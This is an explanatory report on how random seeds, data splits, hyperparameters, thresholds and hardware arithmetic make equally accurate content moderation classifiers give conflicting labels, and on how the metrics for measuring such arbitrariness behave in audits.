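# Arbitrary decisions in content moderation models: how training choices cause them and why outside audits miss them

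## How a moderation classifier is trained and how arbitrary decisions are measured

A content moderation model labels posts as breaking or not breaking a rule, so that a platform can remove, limit or keep them. Developers train the model on examples that people have labelled, and the training includes pseudo-random steps. One number, the random seed, determines the outcome of all these steps. Repeating the same training procedure with a different seed produces a different model. The two models usually do about equally well in tests but give opposite labels to some posts.

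Suppose a news report quotes a racist chant in order to condemn it. A model trained with seed 1 labels the report as hate speech, and the platform removes it. A model trained with seed 42, on the same data and with the same settings, labels it as acceptable, so it stays up. Each model labels 9,200 of 10,000 test posts correctly, so the company has no performance reason to prefer either one. Whether the report stays up then depends on the seed, a number that nobody chose with the report in mind. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the same two seeds and the case of journalistic speech. In the paper's tests of toxicity classifiers, models that differed only in the seed gave conflicting labels to about 34% of statements.

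Two equally accurate models can still disagree on many posts. If each mislabels 800 of the same 10,000 posts, both are 92% accurate. Because there are only two possible labels, they disagree only where one is right and the other is wrong. They therefore never disagree if they mislabel the same 800 posts, and they disagree on 1,600 if their errors don't overlap. When models with similar overall accuracy give conflicting labels to the same input, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this is not a failure by the provider, because whenever a model makes errors, another model can in principle make its errors on different inputs.

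### From a post to an action

The classifier takes the text of a post and outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break a given rule. The platform then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to act, so a small difference in score can change the outcome. With a threshold of 0.90, the news report comes down if the first model scores it at 0.93 and stays up if the second scores it at 0.86.

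Real systems often have a middle band of uncertain cases. Meta explained in *How We Review Content* (2020) that its systems may remove a post when they are nearly certain that it breaks the rules, and that less certain cases go to human reviewers, ranked by how widely the post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. Under this arrangement, the report might be removed automatically with one seed and wait for human review with the other, which is still a large difference to the reporter. Most removals are automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, which also puts the share of content that its technology finds before any user reports it above 90% for most categories of violation.

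The threshold is also a choice. Raising it to 0.95 would keep the news report up under both seeds, but it would also leave up more posts that do break the rule. The standard measures of disagreement take the threshold as given and compare the final labels, not the scores. They also treat moderation as a choice between two labels, although platforms can also reduce a post's reach or attach a warning to it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work.

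### How developers make the classifier

Most developers begin with a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. At Meta, according to *How enforcement technology works* (2022), some teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or interpret text, and others build on those to make specific models, such as one that predicts whether a post is hate speech.

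Gomez and colleagues designed their training pipeline (the data, code, settings and random steps that produce a model) to imitate what a company would do. For their main experiment, they took a version of RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million weights (adjustable numbers), that earlier researchers had already adapted to toxic language. They fine-tuned it on 4,601 human-labeled statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, many of which contain no slurs or swearwords.

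Before training, a developer divides the labelled examples into three parts, a division called the data split. The model learns from the training part. The developer uses the validation part to compare settings and the test part for a final evaluation on posts not used earlier. If the split is random, a different draw would have given the model somewhat different posts to learn from.

The developer also chooses hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples processed before each correction. Other hyperparameters control how many passes the training makes over the data, or how strongly it pulls the weights towards zero. No theory gives the right values, so developers search for good ones. Gomez and colleagues fixed the number of passes at ten and used a search program to try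 learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001, three batch sizes and a range of values for two other settings. The 60 training runs took an average of an hour and twenty minutes each, or about 80 hours in total on a single high-end processor. The search selected a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 32.

The winning run also used a seed of 6. In this kind of fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classification head, a small new layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a text into a label. Neither depends on what a moderation policy forbids. Some learning rates suit a task better than others, but there is no reason to expect a seed of 6 to be better than 7 for recognizing toxic speech.

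The provider deploys only one of the models it trained. The search has usually produced several others of nearly the same quality, each of which would have treated some posts differently. A provider acting in good faith may not know that the models conflict if it has never compared their decisions post by post.

### How far platforms rely on automated moderation

In spring 2020, a month into the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, argued that the automated moderation many platforms were rapidly adopting should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Two of its writers, York and McSherry (2026), later conceded in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it would not be temporary.

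Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most visible case. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts were disabled. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Citing Axios, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI's share of the company's content review had reached 50% by June.

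That title suggests a larger change than other accounts support. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* both draw on a Financial Times report, and both give the target as roughly nine in ten review requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. This is a share of some review tasks, which need not equal the share of staff. The accounts also differ on timing, since The Decoder dates the replacement of the first half of requests to 2025.

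Whether the new systems work better is disputed. Meta says that in its latest tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts what employees told the Guardian in November 2026. They said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse than before, and that teams are at two-thirds or half of their former size. Both accounts can be true, because the systems could improve on average and still do worse in particular languages. Meta's figures come from its own tests, and the employees' complaints don't include a count of errors.

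The evidence Meta collects about its moderation models measures their accuracy. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), every model must meet accuracy benchmarks before deployment, and the company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Many different models could meet these requirements. Meta also publishes a precision figure, which its *Precision* page defines as the share of the content it acted on that violated its policies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that, of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter, the company removed less than 0.1% by mistake. That is a percentage of everything posted, not everything removed, and 0.1% of each hundred billion items is 100 million. Even a precision of 99% would not show whether a model's decisions were arbitrary, because two models can have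 identical precision and remove different posts.

### Arbitrary, wrong, biased and borderline decisions

A decision is wrong if it departs from a correct reading of the rule. Gomez and colleagues call a decision arbitrary if it depends on unjustified choices in the making of the model, so that an equally good model would have decided the other way. (They note that legal and ethical writers may mean other things by the word.) A decision can have either property without the other. The seed-42 model is right to leave the news report up, but its decision is arbitrary because the seed-1 model, which removes the report, was just as eligible for deployment. Now suppose that annotators marked every occurrence of a certain slur as toxic, including its friendly use among members of the group it targets. Every run may then remove the friendly posts too. Those removals would be wrong but stable, so retraining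 on the same labels would not reveal a conflict.

Bias differs from arbitrariness. A biased model treats speech by or about one group systematically worse than speech by or about others. If the bias is in the training labels, it will tend to reappear under every seed, so a majority vote over many runs would remove most of the seed's influence but leave the bias in place. The two can also combine, since a pipeline may produce conflicting labels more often for posts about some groups than about others.

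Some arbitrary decisions concern posts that are hard to judge, but others do not. Gomez and colleagues had individual annotators' judgements for two datasets, and their models disagreed more often about statements on which the annotators had also disagreed. However, the models also disagreed about statements that every annotator had labelled the same way. A decision can therefore be arbitrary, meaning that it depends on how the model was trained, even when the post is not borderline and careful people would agree on how the rule applies to it.

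The distinction matters in practice because platforms can send borderline cases to human reviewers. Meta says that most posts clearly violate its policies or clearly do not, and that people review posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context. A platform can use a classifier's score to pick out the unclear posts, but that score comes only from the model it deployed. If that model scores the news report at 0.97, the report never reaches a reviewer, even if half of the other candidate models would have scored it at 0.40.

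### Measures of disagreement

The statistician Leo Breiman called the underlying phenomenon the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun named and formally defined predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They found it in simple tasks of predicting income and criminal reoffending, and argued that developers should measure and report it as they report test error.

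All the measures start from a set of models that count as equally good. Let h(x) be the label that model h gives to post x, either 1 (violates the rule) or 0 (does not), and let Err(h) be the share of labelled posts on which h(x) differs from the annotators' label. Choose a reference model h₀, for instance the deployed one, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model of the given kind, H, whose error is close enough to that of the reference. In the version of Gomez and colleagues:

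R(ε) = { h in H : Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · Err(h₀) }

Here Err is the error on the training data and the tolerance is relative, so ε = 0.1 allows models with up to 1.1 times the reference model's error. Frohnapfel and colleagues instead use accuracy on test data and a fixed tolerance, so a model belongs to the set if its accuracy is no more than ε below the best model's. The test-based version is closer to how a provider would choose a model, since a model that does well on posts it has already seen may not do well on new ones.

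Nobody can list every RoBERTa model that satisfies such a condition. Researchers have made complete lists only for much simpler kinds of model, such as small decision trees. For other models, they sample by running the training pipeline M times and discarding any model that falls outside the tolerance. Gomez and colleagues varied only the seed between runs. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend also varying the training data, because runs on identical data can miss conflicts that a different sample of posts would reveal.

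Ambiguity, the measure that Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced, takes the point of view of the reference model. It is the share of posts on which at least one other model in the set contradicts it:

Ambiguity = share of posts x for which some h in R(ε) has h(x) ≠ h₀(x)

Arbitrariness drops the special role of the reference and counts a post if any two of the compared models conflict:

Arbitrariness = share of posts x for which some h₁ and h₂ in R(ε) have h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)

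With two labels, the results are the same whenever the reference is one of the models compared, because if two models disagree, one of them must disagree with the reference. The results can differ when the reference is not one of those models, for instance when an auditor compares newly trained models with one downloaded from the internet.

Both measures record only whether a conflict exists. A post that 1 of 35 models flags counts exactly as much as one that 17 of them flag. Pairwise disagreement makes up for this. For a single post it is the share of pairs of models that give different labels, so if k of M models flag the post:

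PD(x) = 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

With 35 models, a post that one of them flags has a pairwise disagreement of 5.7%, and a post that seven of them flag has 33%. Researchers usually report the average over all posts. That average has a simple practical meaning. If a provider replaces its model with another run of the same pipeline, it is the share of decisions that one should expect to flip. (The share that actually flips when one version of a deployed model replaces another is the predictive churn.)

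Frohnapfel and colleagues prefer a measure that a person can read for one case. Their conflict ratio is the size of the minority among the models:

c(x) = min(number of models that output 1, number that output 0) / M

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Anyone who has the set of models can compute it for a new post that has no correct label yet. For a whole dataset, δ-ambiguity is the share of posts whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. Setting δ to 0 gives ordinary ambiguity, and a higher δ excludes posts on which only one or two models differed from the rest.

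### Choosing the tolerance

All of these numbers depend on ε. If the tolerance is very small, the set excludes models that the provider would readily have deployed, and the measures understate the conflict. If it is large, the set includes plainly worse models, whose disagreement with the reference is partly ordinary error, and a provider could fairly say it had good reason to reject them. Gomez and colleagues note that the field has no standard method for choosing ε, and that most papers show how the results vary with it.

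One principled approach begins with the fact that a finite sample measures error imprecisely. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion: from the number of errors and the number of posts, it gives a range of true error rates that are compatible with the count. For 800 errors on 10,000 posts, the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 8.5%. For 80 errors on 1,000 posts, the same observed rate of 8%, it runs from about 6.4% to 9.9%. A rival model with an observed error of 8.4% lies inside both ranges, so the test offers little ground for calling it worse. The interval thus ties the tolerance to the amount of evidence, and more test posts justify a stricter cut. (A comparison of two models on the very same posts can sometimes separate them more finely than these intervals suggest.)

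Gomez and colleagues used a method of this type, which computes the tolerance ε from the reference model's error, the size of the dataset and a chosen confidence level. The confidence level is how sure one wants to be that a model admitted to the set belongs there, so a higher level gives a smaller set. This differs from opinion polls, where higher confidence means a wider interval. In their main experiment, ε was 0.016 at 95% confidence, and 35 of the 40 trained models qualified. At 50% confidence 38 qualified, and at 1% all 40 did.

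Researchers set very different tolerances. The reference model in that experiment had an error of 4.0% on its training data, and a relative tolerance of 0.016 raises the limit only to about 4.06%. In an experiment with decision trees that predict employment from American survey data, Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed an absolute loss of 0.1 from a best accuracy of 77.6%, which admits models with accuracy as low as 67.6%. That tolerance may be adequate for comparing ways of finding conflicts, which was the purpose of the experiment. Conflicts between such models would be weaker evidence that a particular person's result was arbitrary, since few providers would regard a model ten points less accurate as an equal candidate.

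### Why the number of models matters

Suppose an auditor has set the tolerance and every run of a pipeline meets it. The auditor tests the runs on 100 posts. Every possible run gives the same label to 80 of them, half of all runs flag another 10, and a tenth of all runs flag the last 10. The auditor does not know these proportions and can only train some number of models, each with a new seed, and compare them.

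If a fraction q of all runs flag a post, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is 0.5 for the evenly divided posts and 0.18 for those that a tenth of runs flag. The expected pairwise disagreement over all 100 posts is therefore (10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.18) / 100, or 6.8%. Training more models makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its expected value.

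The chance of detecting arbitrariness, by contrast, grows with every model added. A post is left out of the count only if all M models agree on it, which happens with probability q^M + (1 − q)^M. The auditor's chance of catching a conflict is one minus that sum. With five models, the auditor can expect to catch about 94% of the evenly divided posts but only 41% of the others. With 35 models, the figures are nearly 100% and 97%.

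| Models compared | Expected pairwise disagreement | Expected arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 35 | 6.8% | 19.7% |

The pipeline is the same in every row. Two auditors who examined it with 5 and 35 models would report arbitrariness of roughly 13.5% and 19.7% respectively, and both would have measured correctly.

In this example, the figure levels off at 20% because the models can conflict on only 20 posts. In a real pipeline, it may keep rising for as long as the auditor can pay for more runs, because the dataset may contain many posts that only one run in a hundred flags. Each such post has about a 5% chance of being counted as a conflict with 5 models and a 30% chance with 35.

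Pairwise disagreement doesn't drift in this way, but it also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across posts. An average of 6.8% could also come from about 14 posts on which the runs divide evenly, or from about 38 on which a tenth of them dissent, and these are quite different situations for the people who wrote the posts. With δ at 0.2, δ-ambiguity settles at 10% in the example as the number of models grows, because it leaves out the posts that only a tenth of runs flag. Frohnapfel and colleagues plot ambiguity against the number of models, so readers can see whether the curve has flattened.

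An arbitrariness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models were compared, and comparing two pipelines requires the same number of models for each. Gomez and colleagues kept 35 models of one type and 16 of another. The pipeline in the example would show an expected arbitrariness of 19.7% with 35 models and 18.1% with 16, solely because the number of runs differs.

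## How seeds, data splits and hyperparameters change a classifier's decisions

Training a classifier means searching for weights that reproduce the annotators' labels. A few thousand labelled posts cannot determine hundreds of millions of weights, so many different sets of weights fit the labels about equally well. These sets can give different labels to posts unlike those in the training data.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores each post from 0 to 1 for hostile wording and for signs of reporting, such as quotation marks or the word "condemned". Ordinary abuse scores about 0.9 for hostility and 0 for reporting, and harmless chat scores low on hostility. A simple rule flags any post with a hostility score above 0.5. A subtler rule flags a post if its hostility score minus 0.6 times its reporting score is above 0.4. Both rules label the abuse and the chat correctly. But a news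 report that quotes a racist chant might score 0.9 on both features. The simple rule flags it, while the subtler rule leaves it up because the result is 0.36. If the training data contain no such reports, both rules fit the labels equally well. If a test set of 10,000 posts contains one such report, the rules' accuracies differ by 0.01 percentage points.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out test data. They argue that this is a key reason models that pass their tests behave badly in use. Developers usually test on data that resemble the training data, so these tests cannot distinguish models that differ only on unfamiliar cases.

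The final model depends on the path training takes, because training makes many small corrections to the weights and computes each one from the result of the last. Once the model labels the training posts correctly and confidently, the corrections become very small, and the model tends to stay near whichever adequate rule it has reached. A small difference early in the run can therefore persist to the end.

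### Starting weights, the order of examples and dropout

Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights every time, and only the new classification head starts from random values. Those values affect the whole network. In the simplest case, the language model represents a post as a list of numbers z, the head holds a list of weights w, and the score p is a function of their product. If the correct label is y (1 or 0), the usual training method pushes z in the direction

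(y − p) · w

For a toxic post, the label y is 1 and the predicted probability p is below 1, so y − p is positive and training moves the post's representation in the direction of w, the classification layer's weight vector. Because w starts out random, two runs with different seeds initially move the same post's representation in different directions. This also changes the pretrained layers below the classification layer.

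The order of examples matters because each correction starts from the weights the previous one produced. Training on batch A and then batch B generally gives different weights from training on B and then A. Dropout adds a third random element. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of the network's units, which discourages the model from relying on a few of them. The selections differ between runs, and dropout is normally off once the model is in use.

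A single seed often controls all of these. In the toxicity experiment of Gomez and colleagues, it set both the head's starting weights and the order of the examples, so the results do not show how much each contributed. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) gave each its own seed. They fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, 2,100 times on four tasks from GLUE, a general benchmark of language understanding. Starting weights and data order contributed comparably to the variation in performance, and some starting weights did well on several tasks.

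Developers may still have to train a model before they can tell whether its seed is good. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tested five seeds, including the popular 42, on 13 language tasks, and none was best on all of them. Five seeds are too few to contradict Dodge and colleagues, but both results are consistent with having to train first.

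Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the three random elements most directly in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 models, varying only the starting weights in one pool, only the data order in another, only the dropout selections in a third, and all three in a fourth. They kept the models whose accuracy was within a set margin (0.1 to 3 percentage points) of the best in their pool, and counted the test items on which any two of them disagreed.

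On three datasets of tabular or measured features (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms), varying the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. The pool of models in which everything varied gave similar results to the pool in which only the starting weights varied. The number of models cannot explain why starting weights mattered most, because disagreement of this type rises with the number of models compared, and the starting-weights pools often had fewer models within the tolerance. On two image datasets, the differences between the sources were much smaller. Disagreement reached about 50% of items on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple pictures of clothing.

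Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained small networks on census data and on photographs of faces, and measured the gap in error rates between men and women. In 50 runs with the same data order but different starting weights, the gap rose and fell almost in step across runs, with an average correlation of 0.94 on the income task. In another 50 runs with the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04.

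The most recent batches had the strongest influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different points in 50 runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The longer this shared sequence was, the more similar the models' gaps became.

The two studies can both be right because they measured different outcomes. Two runs can make the same number of errors on posts about a group, but on different posts. The gap between groups can therefore stay stable while many individual decisions reverse, and Apicella and colleagues counted those reversals.

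The two studies also trained their models differently. Ganesh and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data, long after accuracy had settled, and used no dropout in their main experiment. With 30% dropout, the correlation under a fixed order fell from 0.94 to 0.80. Apicella and colleagues trained for 100 passes and used 50% dropout in every pool.

Neither ranking carries over directly to a moderation model. Both studies started every weight that training adjusted at a random value. In fine-tuning, only the small head starts with random weights, so starting weights have less room to affect the result. Dodge and colleagues, whose experiment is the closest match to how developers build moderation models, found the two sources comparable, but they compared overall performance, not individual decisions.

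### Seeds in tests on toxic speech

Tests on toxicity data confirm that seeds matter, although most report group-level or overall scores. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned 14 pretrained models with different seeds on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments on news articles, and HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared how often the models caught toxic posts and how often they wrongly flagged harmless ones, between posts that mention religion and posts that don't, and used the larger of the two gaps as their measure.

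Accuracy barely changed on Jigsaw, while the gap shifted by up to 0.05. The gap shifted more on HateXplain. For DeBERTa-large, a model with about 400 million weights, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed, while accuracy averaged over the two classes stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

That range sets a minimum on the number of reversed decisions. If the gap differs by 0.19 between two runs, the flagging rate must differ by at least 0.095 in one of the categories compared, such as toxic posts that mention religion. The two runs must therefore label at least 9.5% of the posts in that category differently. The true share could be much higher, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the rates.

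Predictions may change more often for some groups than for others. On the income data, Ganesh and colleagues found that the share of predictions that changed was almost twice as high for women with high incomes, the smallest category in the training set, as for any other category. Predictions could be similarly unstable for posts about a group that rarely appears in a moderation dataset, though their experiment didn't test this.

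The pretrained model that a classifier is built on also depends on a random seed. To study this effect, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT trained from scratch with identical settings and different seeds. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on seven hate speech datasets. The researchers froze each BERT and trained only a classification head, using three different seeds. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the two classes. Across the combinations of seeds, macro F1 ranged from 0.647 to 0.731 on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, but only from 0.767 to 0.771 on ToxiGen.

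A developer who saw the full range of results on OLID would have good reason to reject the worst combination. On ToxiGen, the developer would have almost no reason to prefer one model over another. Yet Gomez and colleagues' models, also fine-tuned on ToxiGen data, gave conflicting classifications for about a third of statements. The contrast is only suggestive because the two experiments used different training and testing methods.

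### Failed runs

Sometimes a seed simply produces a bad model, and counting its disagreements as predictive multiplicity would exaggerate the problem.

In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds to predict which arguments people find persuasive, without a hyperparameter search. On one dataset of paired arguments, where guessing would be right about half the time, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. If three runs had stayed at 50% and seven had reached about 78%, the average and spread would be almost the same. A provider would discard runs like those three after a routine test.

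Another of their datasets shows why similar accuracy is not enough either. On arguments from an online debate forum, the ten runs had an average accuracy of 51.0%, close to guessing, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. They identified an average of 59% of the persuasive arguments, but with a standard deviation of 26 points, which means that some runs called most arguments persuasive and others called few. Nearly all of these models would fall within a tolerance around the best one, but their conflicts would reflect failure at the task more than a choice between good models.

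Zhou and colleagues' results include both failed training runs and genuine predictive multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models give different answers. In one version of a task on whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Pairs of runs agreed on just 72% of the items, and failed runs probably account for much of the disagreement. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. No run failed, but pairs of runs still gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions.

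Researchers who compare seeds need to remove failed runs first. Baldini and colleagues had up to five failed runs per dataset across their 14 models and excluded them from their averages. The tolerance that defines the Rashomon set also excludes failed runs, provided that the reference model is good.

### The sample of labelled posts

Redrawing the data split changes which posts the model learns from, which posts the developer uses to compare settings and saved models, and which posts are in the final test. With different posts for comparison, the developer may choose different settings or a different saved model. With different test posts, even an unchanged model would get a slightly different score.

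The data split affects learning most for rare types of post. A dataset might include four news reports that quote racist chants, all labelled acceptable. For most of their datasets, Masud and colleagues set aside a quarter for testing and a quarter of the remainder for development, leaving about 56% for training. Under such a split, there is a 10% chance that all four reports end up in the training set and a 4% chance that none do. A model trained on all four may well treat the next such report differently from a model trained on none.

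Whoever trains the model often chooses the split. Only one of the seven datasets that Masud and colleagues used came with a predefined split. *DefVerify* (2024), which examines whether hate speech models follow their datasets' definitions, used random splits of 80%, 10% and 10% for datasets without one. Predefined and random splits are both reasonable, and neither is more correct.

Few studies have directly tested how redrawing the data split changes a classifier's decisions on hate speech or toxicity data. The seed experiments described above do not measure this effect on individual posts, because Apicella and colleagues and Ganesh and colleagues held the split fixed. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work by Friedler and colleagues, who found that the random division of data notably affected fairness measurements.

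There is somewhat more evidence on the amount of training data. Baldini and colleagues trained on increasing portions of each dataset and kept the test posts the same. On Jigsaw, the gap between posts with and without a mention of religion generally kept shrinking after accuracy had levelled off. On the much smaller HateXplain, the gap rose and fell. Across Zhou and colleagues' tasks, larger training sets were associated with greater agreement between seeds, but the correlation was only 0.41. More labelled data may therefore reduce arbitrary decisions, but developers cannot rely on it to do so, or on a flat accuracy curve to show when decisions have settled.

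### Learning rate, batch size and stopping point

Developers can often give a reason for their choice of hyperparameters, unlike their choice of seed. A learning rate that is too high makes each correction overshoot, and one that is too low leaves the model half trained. The batch size affects both the number of corrections and how noisy they are. With 4,800 training posts, batches of 32 give 150 corrections per pass. Batches of 8 give 600, but each is averaged over only 8 posts, so it depends more on which posts happen to end up in the same batch.

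Masud and colleagues' results show where there is no longer a reason to prefer one training choice over another. They kept the pretrained model frozen, trained classification heads at three learning rates and averaged the scores over three seeds. The table gives macro F1 for the most complex head on one pretrained version of RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
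|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.780 | 0.837 | 0.760 |
| HateXplain | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.543 |
| Waseem | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Dynabench | 0.627 | 0.593 | 0.350 |

The highest rate did worst on all four datasets, so a developer can rule it out. On Dynabench it scored 0.35, about what a model would get by giving every post the same label if the two classes were similar in size. Whether 0.001 or 0.01 is better depends on the dataset, and on Waseem their scores differ by a hundredth of a point. A gap that small gives the developer little reason to prefer one model's decisions on the posts where the two models disagree.

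Developers often take a value from software defaults or earlier work. Masud and colleagues used 0.001 in their other experiments because it was the default in a widely used software library, and most of the settings in the *DefVerify* experiments came from earlier papers. Batch size can be just as hard to justify by accuracy. When Apicella and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256 on the spoken letters, with all random elements varying, average accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 86.4%. But they compared models only within each batch size, so they did not measure how many decisions would change if a developer switched sizes. Published counts of such changes in toxicity classifiers are as scarce as those for data splits.

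The developer must also decide when to stop training. Training programs commonly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass, and the developer deploys the one that does best on the validation posts. Baldini and colleagues trained for one to three passes and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy. The candidates' scores may be very close. On 1,000 validation posts, accuracies of 92.0% and 92.2% differ by two posts, and a different draw of validation posts could reverse the order. The developer also chooses which measure to compare. *DefVerify* reports selecting models by macro F1, but also mentions choosing a model with a better loss (the error measure that training minimises) and a slightly worse macro F1.

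Stopping training one pass earlier can change a classifier's behavior as much as changing the seed. Ganesh and colleagues measured the fairness gap between men and women across 200 separate runs and across 200 passes of a single run, and the two distributions were nearly the same. They therefore propose checking successive checkpoints from one run instead of training many models, which in their example takes 50 times less computation. It is unclear how well this would work for a moderation model. Their networks trained for hundreds of passes, whereas fine-tuning usually takes ten or fewer, so early checkpoints may differ because some are undertrained. They also validated the method only for the fairness gap, not for the labels of individual posts.

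A classifier's performance also depends on which pretraining checkpoint it uses. Masud and colleagues tested 84 RoBERTa checkpoints, again with the language model frozen. Hate speech detection scores mostly peaked around the second checkpoint and then fell. With a simple classification head on the Davidson dataset of tweets, the average macro F1 was 0.75 for the second checkpoint and 0.55 for the third. Full fine-tuning would probably narrow these differences, because it can also adjust the pretrained layers.

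### The decision threshold

Changing the threshold reverses decisions in only one direction. If a platform lowers it from 0.95 to 0.90, it starts removing posts that score between the two values and still removes every post it removed before. Changing the seed can reverse decisions in both directions, so that some removed posts stay up and some permitted posts are removed, while the total number of removals stays the same.

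The two sources interact because a score of 0.90 may not mean the same thing in two runs. One run may score 500 of 10,000 posts above 0.90 and another may score 620 above it. If a provider keeps the threshold fixed, the number of removals changes with the seed. The provider can instead adjust the threshold for each model, for example to keep the same precision on validation posts, but then the validation sample influences the threshold as well as the weights.

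Baldini and colleagues tested adjusting thresholds to reduce gaps between groups. This gave some useful compromises between accuracy and fairness on the Jigsaw dataset but worked poorly on HateXplain. A provider with good reason to tune a threshold on one dataset may therefore have less reason to do so on another.

### The arithmetic of hardware and software

Even a finished model with a fixed threshold can give different labels on different machines. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. If s is a post's exact score, t the threshold and δ the numerical error, the label can change only if

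|s − t| ≤ |δ|

The post must therefore lie closer to the threshold than the size of the error.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often changing a language model's arithmetic changes its decisions when the inputs and thresholds stay fixed. The models made yes-or-no predictions about income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission, not content moderation. For a model with 4 billion weights, all 204,204 decisions were the same in standard 32-bit arithmetic as in more precise 64-bit arithmetic on three different processors.

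TF32, a faster mode that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. All of these cases were close to the threshold. The overlap Zhang and Chu report implies that only about 22 decisions changed on both processors, so whose result changed depended partly on the hardware.

Compressed formats had a much larger effect. Many companies run language models with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Running the same model in one such configuration, FP8, changed 1.8% of all decisions (3,654) and 4.1% of those on hospital readmission. Some of the changed cases were far from the threshold. This configuration also rounds the weights and uses different software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of arithmetic. The exact cause matters little to users, because the provider may regard both versions as the same model.

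In a second model, with 24 billion weights, FP8 raised the share of people classified as employed from 45% to 54%. Much of that change resembled the effect of lowering the threshold. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, the difference between their gender gaps shrank from 0.0150 to 0.0026. On an AMD processor running FP8, a decision could depend on which other records were in the same batch. A moderation system with that property could label the same post differently depending on what other users posted at the same moment.

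These figures are for models that have already finished training. During training, each rounding difference feeds into the next correction, so it can grow over thousands of steps. Zhang and Chu cite earlier work in which training on different processors changed both accuracy and the disparities between groups. Apicella and colleagues advise developers who want to reproduce a run to record the software, the hardware and the random state of each element, because a single seed may not be enough to recreate the model.

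## What retraining toxicity classifiers has shown

The most direct evidence that changing the random seed can change moderation decisions comes from Gomez and colleagues, who trained one toxicity classifier 40 times and compared the models' decisions on each post. On 34.2% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 models they kept disagreed. For a second classifier, trained 20 times on a different dataset from the first, the figure was 23.9%. These figures are easy to misread because most of the test posts came from datasets on which the models perform poorly.

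### The models and the test posts

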